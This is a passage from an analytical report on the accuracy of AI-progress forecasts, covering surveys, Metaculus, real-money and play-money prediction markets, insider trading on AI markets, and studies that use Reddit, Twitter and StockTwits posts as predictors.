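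How much the 2022 tournament results count against each group depends on how closely the four questions were related. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's four probabilities would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of averaging 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' did. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chance would be about 1 in 25. If the questions were completely dependent, they would amount to one question, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The true chances must lie between these extremes. The superforecasters' record is strong evidence of poor calibration if the questions were independent, but if they were completely dependent, both groups' results are ordinary bad luck and give little reason to expect the same error next time.

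The evidence for a shared tendency to underestimate AI extends beyond these four questions. The forecasts of 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 came from different people, and most of them underestimated it. Exceptions include the open survey for 2025, whose median for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the result. There is less evidence that superforecasters erred more than AI experts, since the difference is clear mainly in the 2022 tournament and in Todd's small set of questions.

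Early scoring also biases the count toward forecasts that were too slow, because a question about when something will happen resolves early only if it happens early. The Olympiad question is among the 38 resolved ones because AI won gold in 2025. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open, and optimistic forecasts could not yet be marked wrong. A FrontierMath forecast of 75% for 2030 could prove too low as early as 2026, but a forecast of AGI in 2029 can't be proved too optimistic until the end of that year.

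## How open crowds and markets did on AI questions

People who answered the open survey for 2025 predicted most benchmark scores fairly well, but they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. Metaculus has a longer record on AI, though most of its published scores predate ChatGPT. People bet millions of dollars on AI questions in prediction markets, but there is little evidence about how accurate the prices on those questions are.

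### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Every question was optional.

Anyone could enter, but most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

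Metaculus hosted many of the same questions. In February 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed between 7 and 15 forecasters on each.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Survey median | Metaculus median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
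| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | – | 0.625% |

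On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey median missed by an average of 10 points and the Metaculus median by 12, though Metaculus had only about ten forecasters and the survey had about 350. Without FrontierMath, the Metaculus median did better, missing by an average of 7 points compared with the survey's 13. The Metaculus forecasts were also made slightly later, so the comparison is indirect, but it shows no sign that the survey's much larger crowd was an advantage.

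The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. The combined median fell between the two. The later group also started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, which was higher than o3's score in the Epoch AI tests that decided the question.

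Two of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models, so the true best score may have been higher than 1.13. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a partly different test.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their answers thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would draw scrutiny. Others called the tasks hard without extrapolating from earlier results. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and their forecasts were somewhat too high.

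The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. These were yes-or-no questions, so the median probabilities have Brier scores.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
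| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much. On the weapons question, many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in another study. Respondents also had to guess how a company would rate its own products, which depends partly on company policy.

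### Why the crowd missed revenue

The combined revenue figure shown to respondents, $4.7 billion, was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the combined figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure shown, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. Actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. In proportional terms, the old starting figure explains about half of the miss, and underestimated growth explains the rest. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to underestimated growth, since many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

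Respondents could also have confused annualized revenue (the current rate scaled to a full year) with total revenue for 2025, but this was probably uncommon. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full-year total.

When respondents all see the same figure, their forecasts share errors that averaging cannot remove. On benchmarks, respondents disagreed about which trend to continue and how hard the tasks were, so more of their errors could cancel out. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate them, while revenue has no such ceiling. Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

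Some respondents gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, but on revenue only 58% did. All 111 revenue ranges were predictions of the same outcome, so the low figure could come from either one surprising year or general overconfidence.

By contrast, respondents expected too much public concern. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would call technology the country's biggest problem was about three times the actual share. People who sign up for a newsletter about AI may easily overestimate how much other people think about it.

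### Short timelines and long ones

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the short-timeline group had an average score of −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059, where higher is better. That gap of 0.07 is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

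In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machines was 2030. He says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The comparison between the two groups weakens that inference, because if people with later dates forecast benchmarks equally well, we can't use accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose date to believe. Someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still think benchmarks are a poor measure of the abilities that matter.

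Three of Lifland's colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. These are good results, but the list includes only staff who chose to share their names. Cotra came third despite her large miss on revenue.

The organizers closed a second round on 25 January 2026. Its questions covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, among other topics. The forecasts run to the end of 2026, so they have no final scores yet.

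### Metaculus's record up to 2023

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear outcomes, and Open Philanthropy (2023) scored the platform's combined forecast when each question closed. Most of these questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after, so the results may be of little use in judging the platform now.

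Across all 69 questions, the forecasts leaned neither toward fast progress nor toward slow progress. Separating the questions by subject gives a different picture:

| Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecast too little progress |
| Computing power | Forecast too much |
| Number of research papers | Forecast too much |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much, but possibly chance |

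The benchmark result agrees with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts also expected too little progress. The results for computing power and research papers are harder to interpret, because forecasters could get some of those questions wrong without being wrong about AI. Some computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines.

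The scores were mediocre. Open Philanthropy used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and zero means no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, though even a perfect forecaster wouldn't beat it every time. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives more probability than an even spread only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up two thirds of the time.

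Questions with more forecasters were not more accurate. The variance formula from the theory section suggests why. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of 25 is as accurate as 3.0 independent forecasters, and a crowd of 100 is as accurate as 3.3. The questions drew between 25 and 100 forecasters, so a larger crowd could add little accuracy. A broader analysis of Metaculus found that accuracy rose with crowd size. But questions that stay open longer collect both more forecasters and more news, which could produce that result even if the extra forecasters added nothing.

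A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of 34 questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. On the 11 questions with numerical answers, their average score was 1.77, much better than the open tournament's 0.70. The two groups answered different questions, so this is only weak evidence that choosing forecasters carefully improves scores.

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its own forecasts about AI, covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. Its median forecast, which gives recent forecasts more weight, had a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions. A second version, which weights people by past accuracy and then moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. Critics had calculated a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions and called the platform's forecasts about AI close to chance.

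A score of 0.207 reflects modest but real knowledge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 29% or 71% on every question would expect about the same score. In a simulation Metaculus ran assuming its median forecasts were perfectly calibrated, luck alone made the score worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. With only 64 questions, the score is compatible with either good forecasts on hard questions or somewhat poor forecasts.

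Metaculus scored numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns one forecast into many yes-or-no forecasts of the form "will the answer be below x?" and averages their Brier scores. The median scored 0.096 and the weighted version 0.103, compared with 0.172 for an even spread. Extremizing didn't help here. One of the analysts explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, and that extremizing made it more overconfident.

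Newer scoring of Metaculus is less specific to AI. In *Calibration City*, wasabipesto matched 931 questions across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket to compare the platforms on the same events. No platform clearly did best overall, but Metaculus did best on scientific topics.

### What an AI market puts a price on

Traders can bet on when a company will release a model, which model will lead a ranking, or what a company will announce. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on one OpenAI model. It also found that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next year that it had developed AGI. The odds of an announcement may differ from the odds of AGI, because OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it or claim to have built it when most people disagreed.

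Ranking markets generally decide their outcomes using Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. A market recorded by the data site Struct asked which company would have the top model at noon on 31 August 2025, with one display setting switched off. It drew 898 traders and $347,000. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI.

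Similar prediction markets can pay out on different outcomes. DeFi Rate, a trade site, notes that Polymarket's contract for the end of December 2026 pays on the company, while Kalshi's pays on the specific model. If Google's Neon model overtook its Carbon model for first place, a bet on Google would still win on Polymarket, but a bet on Carbon would lose on Kalshi. Kalshi also checks the ranking two hours earlier than Polymarket. The two prices are therefore not comparable as forecasts of who has the best AI.

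A question's wording can matter even more. Traders on Polymarket bet over $6 million on "AI" becoming *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. They anticipated the subject almost exactly, but the magazine chose the "Architects of AI", and both exchanges ruled that bets on "AI" had lost, as 404 Media reported.

Release markets usually ask whether something will happen by a date, so their prices mix doubt about whether it will happen with doubt about when. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separate the two by reading contracts with different deadlines together. Let F(d) be the price for deadline d and π the price for the latest deadline. Then:

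F(d) = π × G(d)

G(d) is the probability that the event happens by date d, given that it happens by the latest deadline. Suppose traders give a model a 20% chance of being released by March and an 80% chance by December. G(March) is then 0.20/0.80 = 25%. The traders are fairly sure that the model will come out this year, and the low March price mostly reflects doubt about the date.

Fan and colleagues analyzed 338 sets of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, the price was on the correct side of 50% for just 56% of the unscheduled events they studied, but for all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. An AI release falls between these two kinds of event, because the company may have chosen a date that outsiders don't know. The study did not cover AI markets,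 so the size of the effect there is a guess.

The same study shows why a headline accuracy figure can mislead. Polymarket reported that its prices were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they settled. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolved No, so someone who always predicted No would have been right in 74% of them while missing every event that happened.

### How accurate the prices have been

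A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS (*AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*) that the exchange's markets, including those on AI progress, are "extremely efficient". Nobody seems to have tested this by publishing accuracy scores for a set of real-money AI markets. The closest substitute is *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), which groups AI with other subjects under "Science, Tech, Health" and reports Brier scores in that category of 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi. Judging by the report's percentages, these scores come from only about 28 and 37 markets, and the questions differed between the two exchanges.

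Scores for a whole exchange also don't show how well its markets forecast AI. Servan-Schreiber found that 88% of the 347,373 Kalshi markets in one calibration dataset had prices between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Most were short-term, recurring contracts, and good calibration on those is compatible with AI forecasts of almost any quality.

Trading can also be thin. On one Polymarket question about the best model on 20 June 2026, Struct showed the favorite at 83% with about $4,000 traded and a rival at 12% with $2,400. One confident trader with a modest sum could probably have moved those prices.

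There is a scored set of AI markets for play money. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers thousands of resolved Manifold markets, grouped by the topic labels that users gave them. Its skill score compares the market's Brier score with that of someone who always forecasts the share b of the group's markets that resolved as Yes:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and someone who knows only the average gets 0. A market can have several labels, so the groups overlap.

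| Manifold label | Markets | Resolved as Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

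For the AI label, these scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08. Prices were slightly more informative than the average rate when a market opened and much more informative just before it resolved. Across all subjects, early prices on markets that lasted about a year carried almost no information beyond the average rate, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a market to forecast AI years ahead. Most of the improvement from extra trading came with the first 1,000 units of play money.

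The analysis left out markets that ended with fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, which nobody could have known when the early forecasts were made. After a commenter pointed this out, the author conceded the flaw and, finding it difficult to fix, planned to withdraw the post. The last column has a related weakness, because someone looking at an open market often doesn't know that it will resolve in three days. The scores are a useful rough guide, but they probably overstate how much a reader can learn from a live price.

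### Trading on inside information

Suppose a share in "OpenAI will launch the product by Friday" costs 20 cents, and an employee who knows that the launch is coming buys until the price reaches 60 cents. The price now gives anyone watching it a better forecast. The employee's profit comes from the people who sold without knowing about the launch. Gizmodo reported that Polymarket's chief executive has praised the incentive this gives people to reveal information.

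The same article describes 13 accounts that were opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI announced its web browser and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. If insiders were behind them, the bets improved the forecast only at the last moment, which is of little use to someone planning months ahead.

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, alleging that the engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on search trends. The US attorney in the case said that the rule against profiting from confidential business information also applies to these markets (Fortune, 2026). By August, Kalshi was also cracking down (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on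 insider trading*).

Insiders may be a small part of what makes market prices informative. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites research on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which 3.14%, about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement in prices toward the right answer. The same research flagged 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on secret information, so most of the informed traders may have been good at forecasting rather than insiders.

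It is difficult to measure how much insiders contribute to a particular price. Nechepurenko uses the share of a price's total movement that happens before the news is public. If a price opens at 20%, stands at 60% just before the announcement and settles at 100%, the share is 0.40/0.80 = 50%. Nechepurenko could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets on military, regulatory and corporate events, and only 12 of those results stayed stable when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. Even a stable result doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because skilled outsiders can also move a price early.

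Unfairness could eventually make the forecasts worse. If ordinary traders expect to lose to employees, some will stop betting, and the price will no longer reflect what they knew. An employee with influence over a launch could also bet on a delay and then help cause it.

### The tempting comparison with expert panels

The open survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel share only one benchmark question, on FrontierMath. The survey's respondents answered it about half a year earlier than the panel's experts but came much closer to the actual result.

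The experts' forecasts were 24% too low. Survey respondents who answered before o3 did slightly worse, at about 30% too low, and those who answered after o3 did better, at about 10% too high. But the three groups had seen different starting scores, and a single outcome is not enough to separate the effect of those scores from the effect of who was forecasting.

The other questions barely overlap. The survey crowd forecast Cybench and 2025 revenue, while the panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro and 2026 revenue. The panel's revenue question also left out xAI. The Forecasting Research Institute soon found that its experts' forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low. Both groups underestimated revenue growth, but the sizes of their errors can't be compared directly because they forecast different years from different starting figures.

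The survey also doesn't cleanly compare a crowd with experts, because almost three quarters of its respondents had some experience in AI. A fair test would give both groups the same questions and background figures in the same week. The panel does this for its own members, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts of the length of software task AI would manage by the end of 2026. It would take many more questions to rank the groups reliably when the differences are that small.

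## Observational studies of forum and social-media data as predictors

Forecasting from posts requires turning text into numbers. This involves many small choices, and a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that fits past data. The best evidence that posts can still help predict outcomes comes from economics, where official statistics provide a new outcome to test forecasts against every month. There is hardly any direct evidence for questions about AI.

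### From posts to a number

*Nowcasting the euro area with social interaction* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2026) uses Reddit to estimate inflation and unemployment in the euro area. Boss, Longo and Onorante, who work at the European Commission, presented the research at a European Central Bank conference on forecasting. Nowcasting means estimating the current month's figure before the official one comes out, so the horizon is close to zero.

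The researchers chose one forum, r/europe, where users opened 759,179 threads and wrote 25 million comments between 2012 and 2023. They searched the opening posts for words such as "inflation", "price" and "job", which left 4,825 threads about inflation and 1,934 about unemployment. The language model Llama 3 then labeled each opening post and comment as a sign that inflation or unemployment would go up (1), go down (−1) or neither (0). To check its labels, the researchers labeled a tenth of the opening posts by hand. The model's F1 score, which measures agreement with the hand labels on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment. Two standard word lists scored between 0.29 and 0.34, roughly what guessing among three labels would achieve.

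Commenters could overturn the label of the opening post. If S is that label and C₁ to C_J are the labels of the J comments, the thread's score is:

L = (S + C₁ + … + C_J) / (J + 1)

One thread began with a neutral headline about record low unemployment in the eurozone. Two of its five comments pointed up, one pointed down and two were neutral, so the score was (0 + 2 − 1)/6 = 0.17. The thread counts as "up" with a threshold of 0.1 but stays neutral with a threshold of 0.3.

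Boss and colleagues added up the thread labels for each day and smoothed the daily totals with a moving average of 30 to 365 days. They fitted a regression to data from 2012 to 2017 and used it to estimate each month from 2018 to 2023, refitting as they went.

Each of these steps gives a researcher a way to produce a false result, usually by accident.

| Step | Choice that can create a false result |
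|---|---|
| Choose accounts or a forum | Picking those already known to have been right |
| Filter the posts | Using keywords that only later events made important |
| Label each post | Using a model that already knows what happened next |
| Add up by day | Letting a few prolific users dominate, or adjusting the threshold and smoothing until the line fits |
| Fit to past outcomes | Matching two series that merely rose at the same time |
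| Test on later outcomes | Trying many versions and reporting the best |

Llama 3 came out in 2024, after the whole test period, so its training data probably included accounts of the inflation of 2021 to 2023. The model was prompted to act as an inflation forecaster. When it labeled a worried post from 2021 as "up", the label may have partly reflected training data about 2022. A model trained only on older text would avoid this problem.

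### How much Reddit helped

The baseline was a simple rule that estimates each month's figure from the previous month's. The table shows how much other predictors reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) from that baseline.

| Predictor | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Best Reddit series | 28% | 17% |
| Average over all 120 Reddit series | 19% | 5% |
| Best index of newspaper sentiment | 7% | 9% |
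| Best inflation swap (a financial contract on future inflation) | 15% | −3% |

Boss and colleagues tried two sets of comments, five thresholds and six smoothing windows, each with and without weighting comments by users' votes, which produced 120 series. They picked the best series by its results in the test period. If 120 independent series with no predictive value each had a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one would do so 99.8% of the time. These series overlap heavily, which makes such a chance result less likely, but the best one's score still overstates its predictive power.

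The average over all 120 doesn't depend on picking the best one. For inflation, it still beats newspapers and swaps by a clear margin. For unemployment, the average gain is only 5%, less than the best newspaper index achieved, and even the best Reddit series had no statistically significant advantage on this measure.

The researchers also tested choosing the smoothing window each month using only past errors. For inflation, the typical error was 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the best fixed window. That is reassuring, although they still used settings chosen with hindsight for everything else.

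Including comments gave better results than opening posts alone for both inflation and unemployment, but more versions of the comment series did so for unemployment. One reason is that most opening posts are links to news, which tracks inflation well, so comments add less for inflation. Only about one in six or seven opening posts contains text by the user. People also have longer to argue about unemployment, because official inflation estimates appear almost as soon as the month ends, while unemployment figures take about another month. Unemployment threads drew more comments per post, and the comments changed the label in 15% of them, compared with 11% for inflation.

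The improvement is modest. When the researchers added comments, the typical error for unemployment fell from 0.11 to 0.10 percentage points, but for a forecaster who chose the window month by month, it was 0.11 with or without them. The Reddit series also gained most of their advantage during the pandemic and the inflation surge, when the simple rule's errors were large. Swaps were more accurate as inflation surged, and Reddit was more accurate once inflation began to fall.

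### Counting tweets before elections

Boss and colleagues fitted their signal to outcomes and tested it on later ones. Researchers who made early election forecasts from Twitter often did neither, and used each party's share of mentions as its predicted share of the vote. In the best-known case, Tumasjan and colleagues counted about 100,000 tweets from the weeks before the 2009 German federal election. Each large party's share of the mentions was close to its share of the vote, with an average error of 1.65 percentage points.

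Jungherr and colleagues replied that the count had covered only the parties already in parliament. The Pirate Party, a new party popular with internet users, had more mentions than any of them but won 2% of the vote. The error also depended on which dates were counted. The original analysis came out after the result was known, and someone forecasting before the election would have had no good reason to leave the Pirates out or to prefer the dates that worked.

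Twitter users also differ from voters. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for surveying social-media users with language models, cites a paper on British users whose title states that Twitter and Facebook "are not representative of the general population". In an election, many of the people tweeting also vote, and pollsters can partly correct for the differences by reweighting their sample by age, education and past vote. No such correction is available for a question about a benchmark, because posters don't decide the score.

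### Skill and luck on StockTwits

If a plain count fails, a researcher might give more weight to knowledgeable people. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, looked for them in 72 million posts by 29,475 users of StockTwits, a social network for discussing individual stocks. A commercial algorithm had labeled each post as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. The researchers measured the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, minus the return that its exposure to market-wide factors would predict. A positive post before an excess gain of 3% scores +3, and a negative post before the same gain scores −3. A user's measured skill is the average of these scores.

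The average user scored −0.67% a month, but luck affects these scores a great deal. The median standard error was 2.86 percentage points, several times the size of the average score. About 19.5% of users had scores significantly different from zero at the 5% level, compared with the 5% or so that luck alone would produce. So some users do differ in skill, but we can't tell from this test which of the 19.5% they are.

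To separate skill from luck, Kakhbod and colleagues assumed that:

measured skill = true skill + luck

In the model, luck is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the user's own standard error. True skill is positive for one group of users, exactly zero for another and negative for the rest. The model finds the group sizes and the typical skill in each group that make the actual scores most likely. It estimates that 28% of users are skilled, 17% are unskilled and 55% are "antiskilled", meaning that their advice loses money on average. Another passage gives the antiskilled share as 56.5%.

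These shares affect how strongly a good record indicates skill. Under the model's estimates, a user whose posts have earned an excess 2% a month, with the median standard error, has only about a 37% chance of being truly skilled and a 43% chance of being antiskilled. Antiskilled users are so common that a modest success is more likely to come from one of them getting lucky than from a skilled user. If the standard error were 0.5 points, the same return would imply a chance of real skill above 99%. The 28% therefore describes the whole population and can't be used to pick out individuals to follow, since fewer than 3% of users were unambiguously skilled.

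Users who were more likely to be skilled had fewer followers, and users who were more likely to be antiskilled had more, so follower counts were a misleading guide to skill. This held even though the researchers counted followers after the last of the posts. A user who posted ten times as much as another was also about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. That difference is small, but an average over all posts gives the heavier poster ten times the weight. Experiments are needed to test whether visibility itself makes popular posts misleading.

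The term "influencer" overstates the reach of most of these users, since the median user had 10 followers. The researchers report that skill lasts, but they compared results from the first year with results from the whole period, which includes the first year, so some agreement was guaranteed. Several posts about one stock in the same week also share nearly the same 20-day return. If the standard errors don't fully allow for that, some of the skill and antiskill the model estimates will be luck.

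The high share of antiskilled users may also be peculiar to stocks. Such users tended to praise stocks that had just risen, and prices often fell back afterward. Benchmark scores don't fall because people were too optimistic about them. The panels and surveys that forecast AI progress also mostly erred by expecting too little, whereas the StockTwits users were too optimistic.

Sites that vet their contributors seem to produce better predictions. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that 56% of authors on the investment site Seeking Alpha and about 94% of professional analysts have some skill at predicting returns. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different methods and data.

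### A map of who gets followed on AI

In 2025, one project tried to curate AI discussion on X without relying on raw follower counts. Its creator picked about 50 accounts by hand for the quality of their posts about AI, then expanded the list in rounds, using data on whom the listed accounts followed. A language model read up to 1,000 posts from each account and judged how much they concerned AI, which kept out people who were merely famous. The creator also removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. The top 740 or so accounts supplied 400,000 posts written since March 2023.

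The ranking worked like PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In the standard version, with N accounts and a constant d usually set to 0.85:

score of an account = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum, over its followers, of each follower's score ÷ the number of accounts that follower follows)

A follow from a high-scoring account that follows few others adds the most to a score. An account with a score of 0.01 that follows 100 people adds 0.000085 to each person's score. If it follows only ten, it adds ten times as much to each.

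This calculation doesn't take into account whether anyone was right. It measures standing among people connected to the original 50, and a different 50 could produce a different ranking. People follow others for news, jokes, technical explanations or agreement, and probably also because of where they work. Unlike an intersubjective score, a follow doesn't involve a forecast.

StockTwits followers all counted equally, so the StockTwits result does not prove that this kind of standing is a bad sign. Researchers' citations are a closer parallel because they also record the attention of knowledgeable people, and they had little or no correlation with forecasting accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested the map directly, though it would be simple to collect dated forecasts from a few hundred of the accounts and correlate accuracy with rank. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.2 would be nearly three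 times its standard error.

The map is more useful for finding people who disagree. A language model summarized each person's views and sorted the accounts into five camps, ranging from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default to people who doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Someone who reads a few accounts from each camp will probably see more varied evidence and errors than someone who reads the top 50. But the cap on followers excludes Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose posts sometimes reveal what their companies are about to do.

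A companion analysis compared posts about AI on Bluesky, whose users lean left, with posts on Truth Social, whose users lean right. Opinion on Bluesky was overwhelmingly negative, while opinion on Truth Social was more mixed, with many favorable posts. An index of enthusiasm for AI would therefore depend heavily on the site it came from. The language model that extracted claims from the posts also took some jokes and sarcasm literally, so it counted a few posts as supporting the opposite of what the users meant.

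### Tests on AI questions

Only one study seems to have tested forum posts as predictors on resolved questions that include some about AI. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and asked them to forecast 216 resolved Polymarket questions. The models could read only material written before a cutoff date, typically about three weeks before the market closed. Each model also answered without the archive, so comparing the two sets of forecasts shows what Reddit added.

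The Reddit archive lowered the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and the best result improved from 0.234 to 0.179. For eight of the models, Ye and colleagues then counted how many wrong answers the archive had corrected and how many right answers it had turned wrong.

| Subject | Answers corrected minus answers spoiled |
|---|---|
| Sports | +16 |
| Awards | +12 |
| Trading and commodities | +7 |
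| Crypto | −3 |
| Technology and AI | −5 |
| Elections and politics | −7 |
| Entertainment | −31 |

The entertainment questions mostly asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and without Reddit data, the models usually predicted no. With it, they treated fans' enthusiastic predictions of success as evidence. Ye and colleagues think the same thing happened on a smaller scale with technology and AI questions, where the loudest posts are opinions that have little to do with the outcome.

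The AI result is weak evidence by itself. A net loss of five answers across eight models is less than one question per model, and the category contains few questions and mixes AI with other technology. The models were also small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and today's best models may be better at distinguishing hype from fact. On the other hand, the researchers used the known outcomes to select questions on which Reddit had strong evidence, which should have favored Reddit. They also dropped posts with a vote score below 5, so the models received mainly posts that other users had liked. The published scores don't show whether Reddit would have improved on the market price, which matters to a forecaster with access to both.

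There seems to be no comparable test for X or LessWrong. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) used a language model to grade the comments in 930 threads from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One of the threads was about the launch of OpenAI. The project is an entertaining way to find old threads worth reading, but it doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. The model had information about later events and no resolution rules fixed in advance. In the project's *Hall of Fame*, some of the top-ranked commenters have only three grades, and one comment got a B although the model labeled it "more summary than prediction".

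The economic and financial studies can fill only part of this gap. Reddit users buy food and look for work, so they observe a little of what the official figures measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably adoption, since people post about the tools they use long before surveys measure that use. Few posters have seen an unreleased model, so there is less reason to expect their mood to predict its benchmark scores. The euro-area study also had 144 months of outcomes for fitting and testing, while most AI benchmarks saturate well before then. Its gains are therefore a poor guide to how large a gain to expect for AI.

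### Posts as votes and posts as leads

The methods above that count or average posts treat each post as a vote, so an "up" or a "buy" counts whether or not the author gives a reason. A post can also point to something a reader can check, such as a new test result, a release date in a company's documentation or a change in how a leaderboard works. The Reddit archive helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices, where posts contained such facts.

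Bettors on AI markets already search social media and ranking sites for clues about which company has the best model (Raab, 2025). One trader, Foster McCoy, made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5. By checking what it measured, he had noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor the model. Anyone counting posts would have recorded those people's enthusiasm as evidence for GPT-5.

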